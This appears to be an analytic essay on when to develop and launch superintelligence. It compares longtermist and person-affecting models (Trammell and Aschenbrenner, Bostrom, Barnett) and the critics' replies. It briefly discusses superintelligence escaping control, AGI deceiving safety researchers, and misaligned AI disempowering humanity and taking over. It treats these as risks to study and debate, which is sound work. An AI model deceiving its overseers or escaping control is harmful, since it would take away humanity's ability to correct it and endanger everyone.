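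Whether this saves humanity depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and above 1, each doubling adds less than the last. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1, because otherwise people don't shift to safety fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which is in line with common estimates. The same result holds at any discount rate, so the government does not have to care much about distant generations.

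They illustrate this with a simulation in which consumption could grow by 2% a year, the government discounts the future by 2% a year, and existential risk today is about 0.1% a year. The risk starts to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of surviving forever is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of these numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast. But a gain of 0.7 points would be worth far more than the resources that Bostrom's civilisation wastes in ten years. If the model is right, someone who cares only about existential risk should welcome faster progress.

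According to a summary of his argument, Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model for making consumption the source of the danger, whereas the worst risks probably come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the newer model avoids this problem because in it technology raises the risk directly. But the newer model still assumes that the risk would fall if people kept their consumption constant and spent all the proceeds of growth on protection. That is plausible for pandemics, where more money buys better detection and more vaccines, but less obvious for a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control.

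The argument also depends on all the relevant kinds of progress speeding up together, or on a government that responds well when they don't. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which danger grows in proportion to technology, while protective measures improve with time regardless of technology and divide the danger by the square of the time elapsed. Humanity may survive if technology grows more slowly than the time elapsed, because the total risk is then finite, but faster growth makes the total infinite and catastrophe certain. Research on AI safety could be in this position if it depends on experiments and institutions that need years that money can't shorten. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also cite two critics who think governments spend far too little on existential safety even by ordinary economic standards.

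The effect of faster science on the total risk of extinction depends heavily on whether it also ends the dangerous period sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a case in which the period begins sooner but doesn't end sooner, so people spend longer in it. In that model, a programme that advances science by a year raises the total risk unless it also cuts the yearly risk of extinction by about 2%.

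### When AI is itself the danger

*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, applies Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument to AI. On its account, if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to danger.

That is true if the danger comes from spending time on each step. But suppose each step carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, however long it takes. The total risk over ten steps is then 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, whether they take five years or twenty. If hurrying doubles the risk of each step, the total rises to about 18%.

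AI can pose both background risk and transition risk. Background risk is the chance of catastrophe that accumulates each year people remain in a vulnerable situation, such as a world with nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes from the change itself, such as switching on a superintelligent system that might escape control, and people face it once, at the launch. A world in which anyone can use AI to design a pathogen has a background risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for moving quickly to better defences may well hold there.

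In slides for an economics meeting, however, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that speed has an ambiguous effect on transition risks, such as "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact", because the effect depends on how steeply the danger rises with the pace of development. If doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk, the total risk stays the same because it lasts half as long. If doubling the pace triples the yearly risk, the total rises by half. Careful policy makes speed more likely to help, but they warn that their model exaggerates this effect by assuming that one safety measure can cover many experiments. That is true of testing waste water for new diseases, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

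In the discussion thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a reader suggested that rushing might be a mistake if the peak of danger is still ahead and high enough. The reader has a point if developers who hurry take more chances and so raise the peak. But if background risk is the only risk, the suggestion is wrong, because faster progress shortens the time at the peak without raising it.

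The newest version of the paper, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner released in December 2025, concludes that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and may be high. It also explains that this rate can be finite, because faster growth adds to transition risk when danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. Above that rate, slowing down makes humanity safer, but we can't tell from the model whether AI companies have passed it. Some readers have nonetheless taken the paper to mean that faster is always safer. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, declares that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure", though it quotes the paper's explanation of why the safest rate can be finite.

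*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that in a world run by very powerful AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk, faster growth raises the yearly chance of extinction. It also finds that if the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer (γ above 1), society should accept very little risk of extinction, however much faster AI makes the economy grow. This makes it hard to argue both that faster growth will make us safer and that the wealth it brings is worth the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner need γ above 1 for wealth to pay for safety, but the same assumption makes further wealth a poor reward for risking everyone's life.

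### How long to wait before launching

Since a superintelligence might also end other dangers, McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, suggests that delay tends to reduce total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of the others. A simple model makes this more exact. Let *h* be the background risk per year, and *p*(*t*) the chance that launching a superintelligence after *t* years causes a catastrophe. Assume that a successful launch ends the background risk for good. The chance that humanity survives the wait and then the launch is

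*e*^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

Each further year of waiting multiplies the first factor by slightly less than 1 and may raise the second. The best moment to launch is when the two effects balance, which is when

−*p*′(*t*) / (1 − *p*(*t*)) = *h*.

Here −*p*′(*t*) is the rate at which the launch risk is falling, so the left side is the yearly percentage gain in the chance of a safe launch. The right side is the yearly chance of being destroyed first. If the left side is larger, people should wait. McAleese's comparison leaves out the rate of improvement, which matters as much as the size of the risk.

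Suppose a launch today would have a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and research reduces this risk at a continuous rate of 10% a year. After *t* years, the risk is 0.2 × *e*^(−0.1*t*). The best time to launch is when it has fallen to *h* / (*h* + 0.1), where *h* is the annual background risk. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, this threshold is just under 1%, which takes about 30 years to reach. If the background risk is 1% a year, the threshold is about 9%, which takes about 8 years.

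Launching today gives an 80% chance of success. At the lower background risk, waiting 30 years raises that chance to 96%, even though humanity has a 3% chance of destroying itself in the meantime. At the higher background risk, waiting 30 years lowers the chance of success to 73%, and even a wait of the best length raises it only to 84%.

A background risk of 0.1% a year is roughly 10% a century. That is high for dangers other than AI, since the usual longtermist estimate of 15% to 20% includes AI. It also matches a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for today's overall risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses much lower estimates of yearly extinction risk, one from domain experts and one from superforecasters (people with excellent records at prediction). The table shows what each figure would imply as the background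 risk, with the same 20% launch risk falling by 10% a year.

| Background risk per year | Source of the figure | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | invented | 8 years | 9% | 84% |
| 0.1% | Stern | 30 years | 1% | 96% |
| 0.00385% | domain experts | 63 years | 0.04% | 99.7% |
| 0.00016% | superforecasters | 94 years | 0.002% | 99.98% |

If natural dangers were the only reason to hurry, the best wait would be even longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 per year, which would make the best wait at least 98 years. But most of the benefit of waiting comes early. On the superforecasters' figure, the first 30 years raise the chance of success from 80% to 99%, and the next 64 add only one more percentage point.

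These estimates suggest that protection from other dangers is a weak reason to launch a superintelligence that has a 20% chance of destroying humanity. The estimates may be too low, since they cover only extinction and not, for example, a permanent worldwide dictatorship. But the relevant background risk includes only dangers that a superintelligence would remove, which excludes nuclear war if people would go on fighting such wars after the launch. The model also ignores happiness and suffering before the launch, including the deaths from age and disease that an earlier superintelligence might have prevented.

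It also assumes that whoever decides cares about humanity as a whole. A government that fears defeat by a rival faces a much higher yearly risk of its own destruction. If that risk is 1% while humanity's is 0.1%, the government would launch at a 9% risk of catastrophe, although it would be best for everyone to wait until the risk of catastrophe falls to 1%. Better safety techniques could then backfire, because the government might launch once they bring the risk below 9%, while the risk to humanity is still far too high.

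The best time to launch depends heavily on how fast the launch risk falls. If research reduces it by only 1% of its current value each year, the best wait at a background risk of 0.1% is about 79 years, and waiting that long raises the chance of success only from 80% to 84%. At a background risk of 1%, progress that slow would not justify any wait. If the launch risk stays at 20% regardless of the wait, any background risk makes it better to launch at once.

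## What follows if only people alive today count?

In the launch model above, a 30-year wait carried only a 3% chance that humanity would destroy itself first. The model left out everyone who would die of age and disease in those 30 years. On a person-affecting view, their deaths are the main harm of waiting. Bostrom put safety first in 2003 for the sake of future generations, who don't count on this view.

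Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out when to launch a superintelligence if only existing people matter. He treats this person-affecting view as only one way of looking at the problem, leaves future generations for later work, and sets aside matters he calls "arcane", such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. He also says his results don't support any particular policy by themselves.

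Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Bostrom replies that if nobody builds it, everyone alive today will still die, most of them within a few decades. He therefore rejects the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation.

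### Launch now or never

Suppose the only options are to launch a superintelligence today or never build one. The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years, since life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

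If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, life expectancy after it is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years if *x* is below about 97%.

The general formula also allows for better or worse lives. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching is then better than never launching if

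*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

The formula gives these limits:

| Life expectancy after launch | Life no better | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 93% |

In the second row, superintelligence doesn't cure ageing and adds only 20 years of life. People who want only to maximise their life expectancy should still accept a one-in-three chance of death for those extra years.

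These limits apply only when people can't delay the launch. A launch with a 90% risk gives 140 expected years of life, compared with 40 without a launch. But if ten years of safety research would cut the risk to 30%, waiting would give about 770 expected years, even after accounting for people who die in the meantime.

### How long to wait

Bostrom next assumes that safety research steadily reduces the launch risk. Let *p*₀ be the risk today and *r* the continuous rate at which it falls, so that the risk after *t* years is *p*(*t*) = *p*₀ × *e*^(−*rt*). The expected number of remaining life-years is

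*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)) / *m*₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best date, consider one more year of waiting for someone who is still alive. It has three effects on expected life-years:

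- It adds a year of life before the launch, worth 1.
- It makes the launch safer, which is worth *r* × *p* / *m*₁.
- It brings a chance *m*₀ of dying first, which costs *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) / *m*₁.

The gains equal the loss when the risk has fallen to

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

People should launch at once if the risk is already below *p**, and otherwise wait (1/*r*) × ln(*p*₀ / *p**) years.

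Suppose the risk falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year. With *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400, *p** is 0.0243 / 0.125, or about 19.4%. If the risk is 20% today, the best wait is about 0.3 years. If it is 50%, the best wait is about 9.5 years. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 8 months and 9.4 years for the same two cases, because it uses 10% to mean that a tenth of the remaining risk disappears each year, which is a slightly faster decline.

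For someone who initially puts the risk of catastrophe at 50%, waiting 9.5 years raises expected life from 700 years to about 899. Waiting 30 years lowers it to 666, because more than half the people in the model die before the launch. If the initial risk is 20%, the 30-year wait that gave humanity its best chance of survival in the previous model cuts existing people's expected life from 1,120 years to 676.

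The starting risk affects how long people wait to launch but not the risk they accept when they do, which in this example is a 19.4% chance of killing everyone.

The best wait before launching AGI is shorter when safety research is either very fast or very slow. If the starting risk is 50%, Bostrom's tables put the best wait at 9.4 years when research removes 10% of the risk each year, but at only 1.7 years when it removes 90%, because the work is soon done. If research removes only 1% a year, the best wait is zero, because people would die faster than the technology became safer. Long waits make sense only when the risk is very high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

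### How many people die during a delay?

Assuming that everyone faces the same constant death rate overstates the harm of delay. With a constant rate, an average of 40 remaining years implies that 2.5% of people die each year. But Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of a population of eight billion. The 40-year average and the 0.8% death rate can both be right because most deaths come late in life, so a typical person with 40 years left is unlikely to die in the next ten.

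A short delay can save more lives than it loses if research reduces the risk quickly enough. Suppose the risk that launching AGI kills everyone is 20% and falls by 10% of its current level each year. One day of research then reduces the risk by about 0.0055 percentage points, which saves 440,000 lives in expectation, more than twice the number of people who die that day. If 0.8% of people die each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to just under 7%, which takes about 11 years from a 20% start and 20 years from a 50% start. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

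The investor who hastens AGI by four minutes faces the same trade-off. About 470 people die in four minutes, so a safe superintelligence that arrived four minutes sooner might save them. But at a 20% risk, four minutes less safety research would cause about 1,200 more deaths in expectation. Her investment does good on this view only if the risk is already low, or if safety research is making little progress.

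So the case for an early launch at a risk near 20% depends on a simplified death rate. But even with the real death rate, existing people should accept far more risk than longtermists would, and should wait years or decades rather than centuries.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom adds three complications. The table shows the effect of each when research removes a tenth of the risk every year.

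| Version of the model | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only life-years count | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Same discount, life after launch twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
| Same discount, life after launch ten times as good | none | 4.1 years |
| Same discount, life twice as good, moderate risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

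Discounting future wellbeing usually means that people should wait longer, because most of the benefit lies centuries ahead while the danger is immediate. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years people can expect anyway are worth about 18. If the choice is between now and never, the highest risk worth taking therefore falls from 97% to 44%.

If life after the launch would be much better than life today, an impatient person also dislikes waiting for it. With a starting risk of 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if the launch leaves quality of life unchanged, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if quality of life doubles.

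Even if the future after AGI would be infinitely good, people should delay the launch if the risk is high enough. When that future is good enough, the years before the launch hardly matter, and people should maximise their chance of reaching it. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, they should still wait if the risk is above 34%.

Risk aversion also favours waiting. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, although it leaves their expected lifespan the same. Bostrom represents this by making the value of a life grow more slowly than its length. In his main version, twice as much good life is worth about 1.7 times as much, in line with studies of how people value extra years. People then wait until the risk falls to about 18% if it starts at 20%, or about 21% if it starts at 50%. These thresholds are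 high for risk-averse people, partly because this moderate risk aversion is quite weak, and they also depend on the exaggerated death rate.

### Fast to AGI, then a short pause

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then test the system itself under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Until then, they have to study weaker systems and guess how AGI will behave. He expects progress to slow again as they run out of easier problems.

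In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year until it arrives. After that, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for three and a half months, then by 25% over the next year, by 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year from then on. A 50% risk today would fall to about 30% by the time AGI arrived and to 15% after another 16 months. The best pause is about 16 months if the risk today is 50%, and three and a half months if it is 20%.

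If people can also hasten AGI, they can reach this productive period sooner and then wait before launching it, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk starts at 20% in the same scenario, they do best to get AGI immediately and launch it after 16 months. If it starts at 50%, they should launch in about four years, a year before AGI would otherwise have existed.

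The argument for hurrying to AGI depends heavily on the burst of safety progress that Bostrom assumes without measurements. Researchers would plausibly learn a lot from the real system, but a system capable enough to be useful to them might also be capable of deceiving them or escaping. The strategy also requires a developer to stop just when the technology becomes most valuable. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up some of its lead, because such a pause ends by itself when competitors catch up. He admits that leads are only a few months, which may be too short for the pause he recommends.

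He is more worried about government bans, which could drive research underground or into military projects, create a powerful apparatus of control, or become permanent. An early pause that seemed pointless could also make people less willing to pause later. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are.

Safety tests improve on a fixed pause. Bostrom models a system whose risk could be anything from 1% to 99%. Researchers test it each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing a test equals its remaining risk. A system with an 80% risk would fail four tests in five, but a single result is weak evidence of whether the risk is 10% or 20%. If the developers initially think a 10% and an 80% risk equally likely, a pass raises the probability of the 10% risk to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, and a failure lowers it to 11%.

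In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average launch risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years because safe systems can launch early. In both cases, the tests help only if developers act on the results.

### The old and the young want different dates

People alive today have conflicting interests in when to launch, which an average doesn't show. In the first timing model, the risk starts at 50% and falls at 10% a year. If each person has a constant death rate that matches their own life expectancy, someone with ten years left should want to launch within a month, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years. The real gap is probably larger, because a young person's chance of dying in the next few years is much lower than a constant death rate implies. Ill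 and miserable people also have less to lose than healthy and comfortable people.

Bostrom considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. He thinks it favours an earlier launch, since the old and the sick can't wait long and the poor have most to gain from abundance. He says that people in rich countries have more years left on average, even though poor countries have younger populations.

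This result depends on how one judges who is badly off. An 80-year-old has few years left but has already had a long life. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to favour the young just because they have had fewer years. He imagines that there is only one dose of a treatment for a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old, who will both die at 30 without it but would live to 50 with it. He thinks their claims are equally strong, or that the 20-year-old's is perhaps stronger.

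Someone might instead think that about 70 years make a full life and extra years add little. The young would then be risking a normal lifespan mainly for a better quality of life. If life after the launch were twice as good but no longer, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching would be 50% instead of 97%. If life were neither longer nor better, no risk would be acceptable.

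Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the pain and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it provides little evidence about how much anybody would value their eight-hundredth year. The 97% limit depends on giving that year full weight.

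### Wealth is a weaker reason than health

In a 2024 paper on what he calls the AI dilemma, the economist Chad Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones imagines a utilitarian planner who decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value, measured by γ in the previous section.

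Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that while the AI runs, consumption grows by 10% a year and there is a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that both the growth and the risk stop when the planner switches it off. Suppose people today value a year of life as much as five years' consumption. Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because a 10% rise in consumption is then worth as much as avoiding a 1% chance of extinction.

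| γ | How long to run the AI | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 years | 39% |
| 2 | 6 years | 6% |
| 3 | 3 years | 3% |

When γ is 1, people keep gambling until they are about 150 times richer, but when γ is 2, they stop before their consumption doubles. The same shift from consumption to safety occurs in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Jones and a colleague used it in earlier work to explain why richer societies spend a larger share of their income on health.

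Bostrom reports that the tolerable risk rises greatly in Jones's model if AI also reduces mortality. Extra years don't lose value the way a second car does, because people are risking years of life to gain more of them. If AI doubled everyone's remaining life without making them richer, people could accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 50% without lowering their life expectancy, whatever the value of γ.

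Life extension is therefore the best reason for haste on a person-affecting view. A person who expects AI to make people rich but not much healthier should accept only a small risk, unless γ is near or below 1. Someone who expects a cure for ageing can reasonably accept much more risk.

### Would superintelligence cure ageing soon?

Nobody knows whether superintelligence would cut death rates quickly. Bostrom himself warns that AI systems slightly short of AGI are unlikely to, since new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Superintelligence could face some of the same obstacles.

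The table uses the first timing model, with a 20% risk falling at 10% a year, and replaces one medical assumption at a time with an invented alternative.

| Medical assumption | Launch when the risk falls to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence cures ageing at once | 19.4% | 0.3 years |
| The cure comes 20 years after launch | 19.1% | 0.5 years |
| There is a 10% chance of a cure, and otherwise nothing changes | 15.5% | 2.6 years |
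| Superintelligence adds only 20 years of life | 6.7% | 11 years |
| People could expect 80 more years without superintelligence | 10.5% | 6.5 years |

A 20-year wait for a cure hardly affects the best launch date, because people would face the same wait whenever the launch took place. Even a 90% chance of no cure delays the best date by only a little over two years. The small chance of living 1,400 years still dominates the calculation, much as tiny chances of enormous populations dominated the longtermist one. Anyone who finds that reasoning fanatical in the longtermist case has reason to be wary of it here too.

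The last row matters more because if doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence, people alive today would lose less by waiting while others made superintelligence safe. Bostrom agrees. He says that if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, existing people would lose no more from a 50-year wait than they now would from one of less than ten years. Several readers complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his conclusion. He replied that longevity research has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late.

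Other readers proposed cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them. If it works, someone who dies during a delay may still get a long life. Bostrom thinks present methods may already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up for them. The case for an early launch is weaker for the people who do.

The model also leaves out futures worse than death. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where many people debate AI risk, one critic feared that powerful people might control the superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If 1,400 years of servitude were as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, each percentage point of risk of that outcome would count as much as two percentage points of risk that everyone dies.

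### Future generations and people's own wishes

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is shocked that Bostrom, a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, published a paper that mostly favours moving quickly. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a form of deniability, in which readers will take away the case for speed but Bostrom can tell critics that he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if the promised work on future generations might come too late.

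Häggström correctly points out that Bostrom's results include launching immediately at a 95% risk. Those results occur in the simplest timing model when safety research achieves nothing, so the choice is between launching now and never launching. If research reduces a 95% risk by a tenth every year, Bostrom calculates that the best wait is 15.5 years.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, attacked the choice of a person-affecting view itself. He compared it to the view of someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't care how many others he kills. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality and probably left no descendants. He also objected that Bostrom, in his conclusion, calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence without adding that this holds only if future people don't count.

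Bostrom replied that he wouldn't claim the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it might be one part of a more complicated ethics, or one party in a "moral parliament" where different theories share power. He also argued that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now.

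Habryka accepted that governments favour the living, but said this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. He argued that politicians would surely call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if all those alive went on to lead happy lives. Another participant doubted that most people care much about the distant future. He cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked the question in its simplest form did not find extinction uniquely bad.

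The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. A view that gives weight only to existing people could still count these wishes, but Bostrom's calculations mostly leave them out.

Bostrom expects people's concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, because an old person may prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, while a young person may prefer an earlier one for the sake of his grandparents. That works for relatives who are alive now, but it doesn't cover unborn grandchildren or the hope that humanity will continue. Those concerns favor a later launch, and no similar concern favors an earlier one. Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences and says they belong in an analysis of existential risk, which he defers.

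Even mild concern for the future changes the answer considerably. One reader tested this by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the example with a 20% risk, they could then wait about 10.6 years instead of 0.3, reducing the risk at launch from 19.4% to about 7%. The expected loss is large in years but a small share of life expectancy, which changes fairly little for launch dates near the optimum. People can therefore reject the earliest date in Bostrom's model without being longtermists, as long as they care somewhat about what happens after them.

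### Most lives for a few long ones

Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A reader saw the ugly implication that killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years would be better than doing nothing, because people would get an average of 42 years each instead of 40. In the model, this massacre is also just as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives 1,400 years.

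The reader added that the massacre is better for future generations than the gamble, since the survivors could have children. If the massacre is plainly monstrous, a gamble that might leave nobody alive seems at least as bad.

Bostrom replied that he had not meant his simple model to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that his later models include more of what people care about. He also pointed out that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. In the gamble everyone shares the same fate, whereas in the massacre a few people get extremely long lives because the rest have died.

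That difference is real, but the objection still applies to the later models, with smaller numbers. Launching at a 19.4% risk has the same expected death toll as killing about 1.6 billion people. Many people think it is wrong to kill some people to benefit others, even when total life-years rise, and comparing life expectancies alone can't account for that belief.

### Who may take the risk?

A patient who has a dangerous operation risks her own life and can refuse, whereas a company that launches a superintelligence risks everybody's life. Häggström concedes that requiring every person on Earth to consent would amount to a complete ban, which he thinks goes a bit too far. But he wants the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. He suspects that most people would be appalled by the offer of a thousand-year life in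 exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. Telling them that they misunderstand their own interests would be a kind of paternalism, which he thinks is indefensible when the risk is 95%.

Kulveit made a similar point about the surgery comparison, saying that in Bostrom's analysis a utilitarian planner decides on the operation and the patient has no say. Bostrom answered that although the patient normally makes the final decision, someone can still work out the risks and benefits to help her choose. He said the same analysis can inform a decision about AI, whoever ought to make it. He expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he is more interested in what different people should push for.

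This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone the right to act on the result. An AI company can't claim a patient's consent just because a launch would raise the patient's life expectancy. Consent matters even more because people's interests differ so much. In the example with a 50% risk, someone with ten years to live wants the launch within a month, while someone with 60 years to live would be risking her life for his benefit if she agreed to a launch less than 13 years away.

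## Would a future run by AI be worth less to a utilitarian?

How much a total utilitarian should give up to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI depends on *w*, the share of the future's value that would survive one. Many effective altruists who want to delay AI treat *w* as close to zero. In 2025 Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, argued that they rarely give a utilitarian reason for doing so. His argument runs as follows:

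1. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would destroy nearly all future value, because no later civilisation would settle the universe.
2. A misaligned AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably carry on a civilisation of its own, and that civilisation could settle the universe.
3. A utilitarian counts every sentient being's wellbeing equally, whatever its species and whatever it is made of.
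4. A takeover would therefore lose most of the future's value only if AI minds would produce much less wellbeing than humans would.
5. People who argue for delay seldom offer evidence that this is so.
6. The usual case for delay therefore rests on a preference for the human species, which is not a utilitarian reason.

Barnett criticizes the usual utilitarian argument for delay, but he accepts that someone could make a consistent one, for example by showing that AIs would not be conscious or that misaligned AI would cause immense suffering. He also thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people who died.

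On the purely utilitarian question, he withholds judgment because he sees reasonable arguments on both sides. He supports acceleration, with adequate safety measures, mainly for the sake of people alive now. He imagines a ten-year pause that halves a 2% risk of catastrophe. About 68 million people would die each year, so the pause would result in 680 million deaths if AI could have saved them all. The lower risk would save about 82 million lives in expectation. One critic accepted this reasoning if future people count for nothing and the pause removes less than about one percentage point of risk a year, but he expected a pause to remove more.

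An earlier essay by Barnett, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, compares three moral views:

| What matters | Value of aligning AI | Value of delaying AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing over the long term | Unclear, perhaps about neutral | Unclear |
| Survival of the human species | Clearly good | Clearly good if AI threatens the species |
| People alive now or soon | Clearly good | Probably bad if the risk is below one in three |

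Barnett finds the second view unattractive. Someone who holds it might delay a cure for ageing by a century, letting billions of people die, to make extinction one percentage point less likely.

### Is it speciesist to prefer humans?

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Peter Singer, whose drowning child argument inspired effective altruism, made opposing speciesism a large part of his ethics, so the accusation is serious within the movement.

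Barnett compares an AI takeover to ordinary generational turnover, in which everyone alive today will die and be replaced by people who do not yet exist. He thinks it isn't obvious that AI successors would be much worse than human ones. One critic answered that later generations share most of our values because they inherit our genes and culture, whereas AIs would share far fewer. A utilitarian can use this reply only if human values tend to produce more wellbeing than AI values.

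Another critic pointed out that many longtermists expect a future full of emulated people, meaning digital copies of human minds. These copies have no human genes, so these longtermists evidently want to preserve something other than biology. Barnett thinks this preference still favours the human species, in a broader sense. He is right about anyone who would choose an emulated human over an equally happy AI. But a utilitarian could reasonably prefer emulations on the grounds that they are more likely to be conscious, since a faithful copy of a brain should reproduce whatever makes the brain conscious.

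Barnett also tried to show that most people don't care much about the human species. In his first scenario, everyone alive gets another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, after which sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the second, everyone has two hellish years and dies in pain, but a new set of humans replaces them. He suspects that most people would choose the first. They probably would, but the first scenario also offers a far longer and happier life, so the choice shows only that people would not give up that much to save the species. In a fairer test, the people alive now would have the same lives in both scenarios, and only their successors would differ.

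### Would the AI be conscious?

For a hedonistic utilitarian, who thinks only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, an AI with no experiences has no more moral value than a calculator. Barnett gives two reasons to expect advanced AIs to be conscious. First, consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, yet the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Second, most leading theories explain consciousness mainly by how a mind processes information, not by what it is made of. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. A computer could have a similar structure.

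Neither reason shows that any particular AI will be conscious. Octopuses and humans both evolved under pressure to find food, avoid injury and control a body. Barnett thinks AIs might face similar pressures if developers train them to work in complicated physical environments, but a system that runs in a data centre and designs factories might not. An AI that has learned to write like a human can describe feelings without having any, so its reports are poor evidence of consciousness.

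Doubts about whether computers can be conscious support delay less than they seem to. On Bostrom's estimates, the stakes are a million billion times higher if digital minds can be conscious. A total utilitarian who gives digital consciousness even a 1% chance should therefore focus mostly on the case where it is possible, and there a misaligned AI's systems might be conscious too.

The more relevant doubt is that a misaligned AI might build conscious minds less often than people would. Suppose consciousness depends on details of a computer's design that don't affect how well it works. People who cared about consciousness could choose the conscious designs, while an AI that didn't care would choose whichever was cheaper. Barnett expects people to choose the cheaper design too, because most of them will want the goods and services that AIs produce and give little thought to what the AIs feel.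 If he is right, the number of conscious minds will depend mainly on engineering costs, whether people or AIs are in charge.

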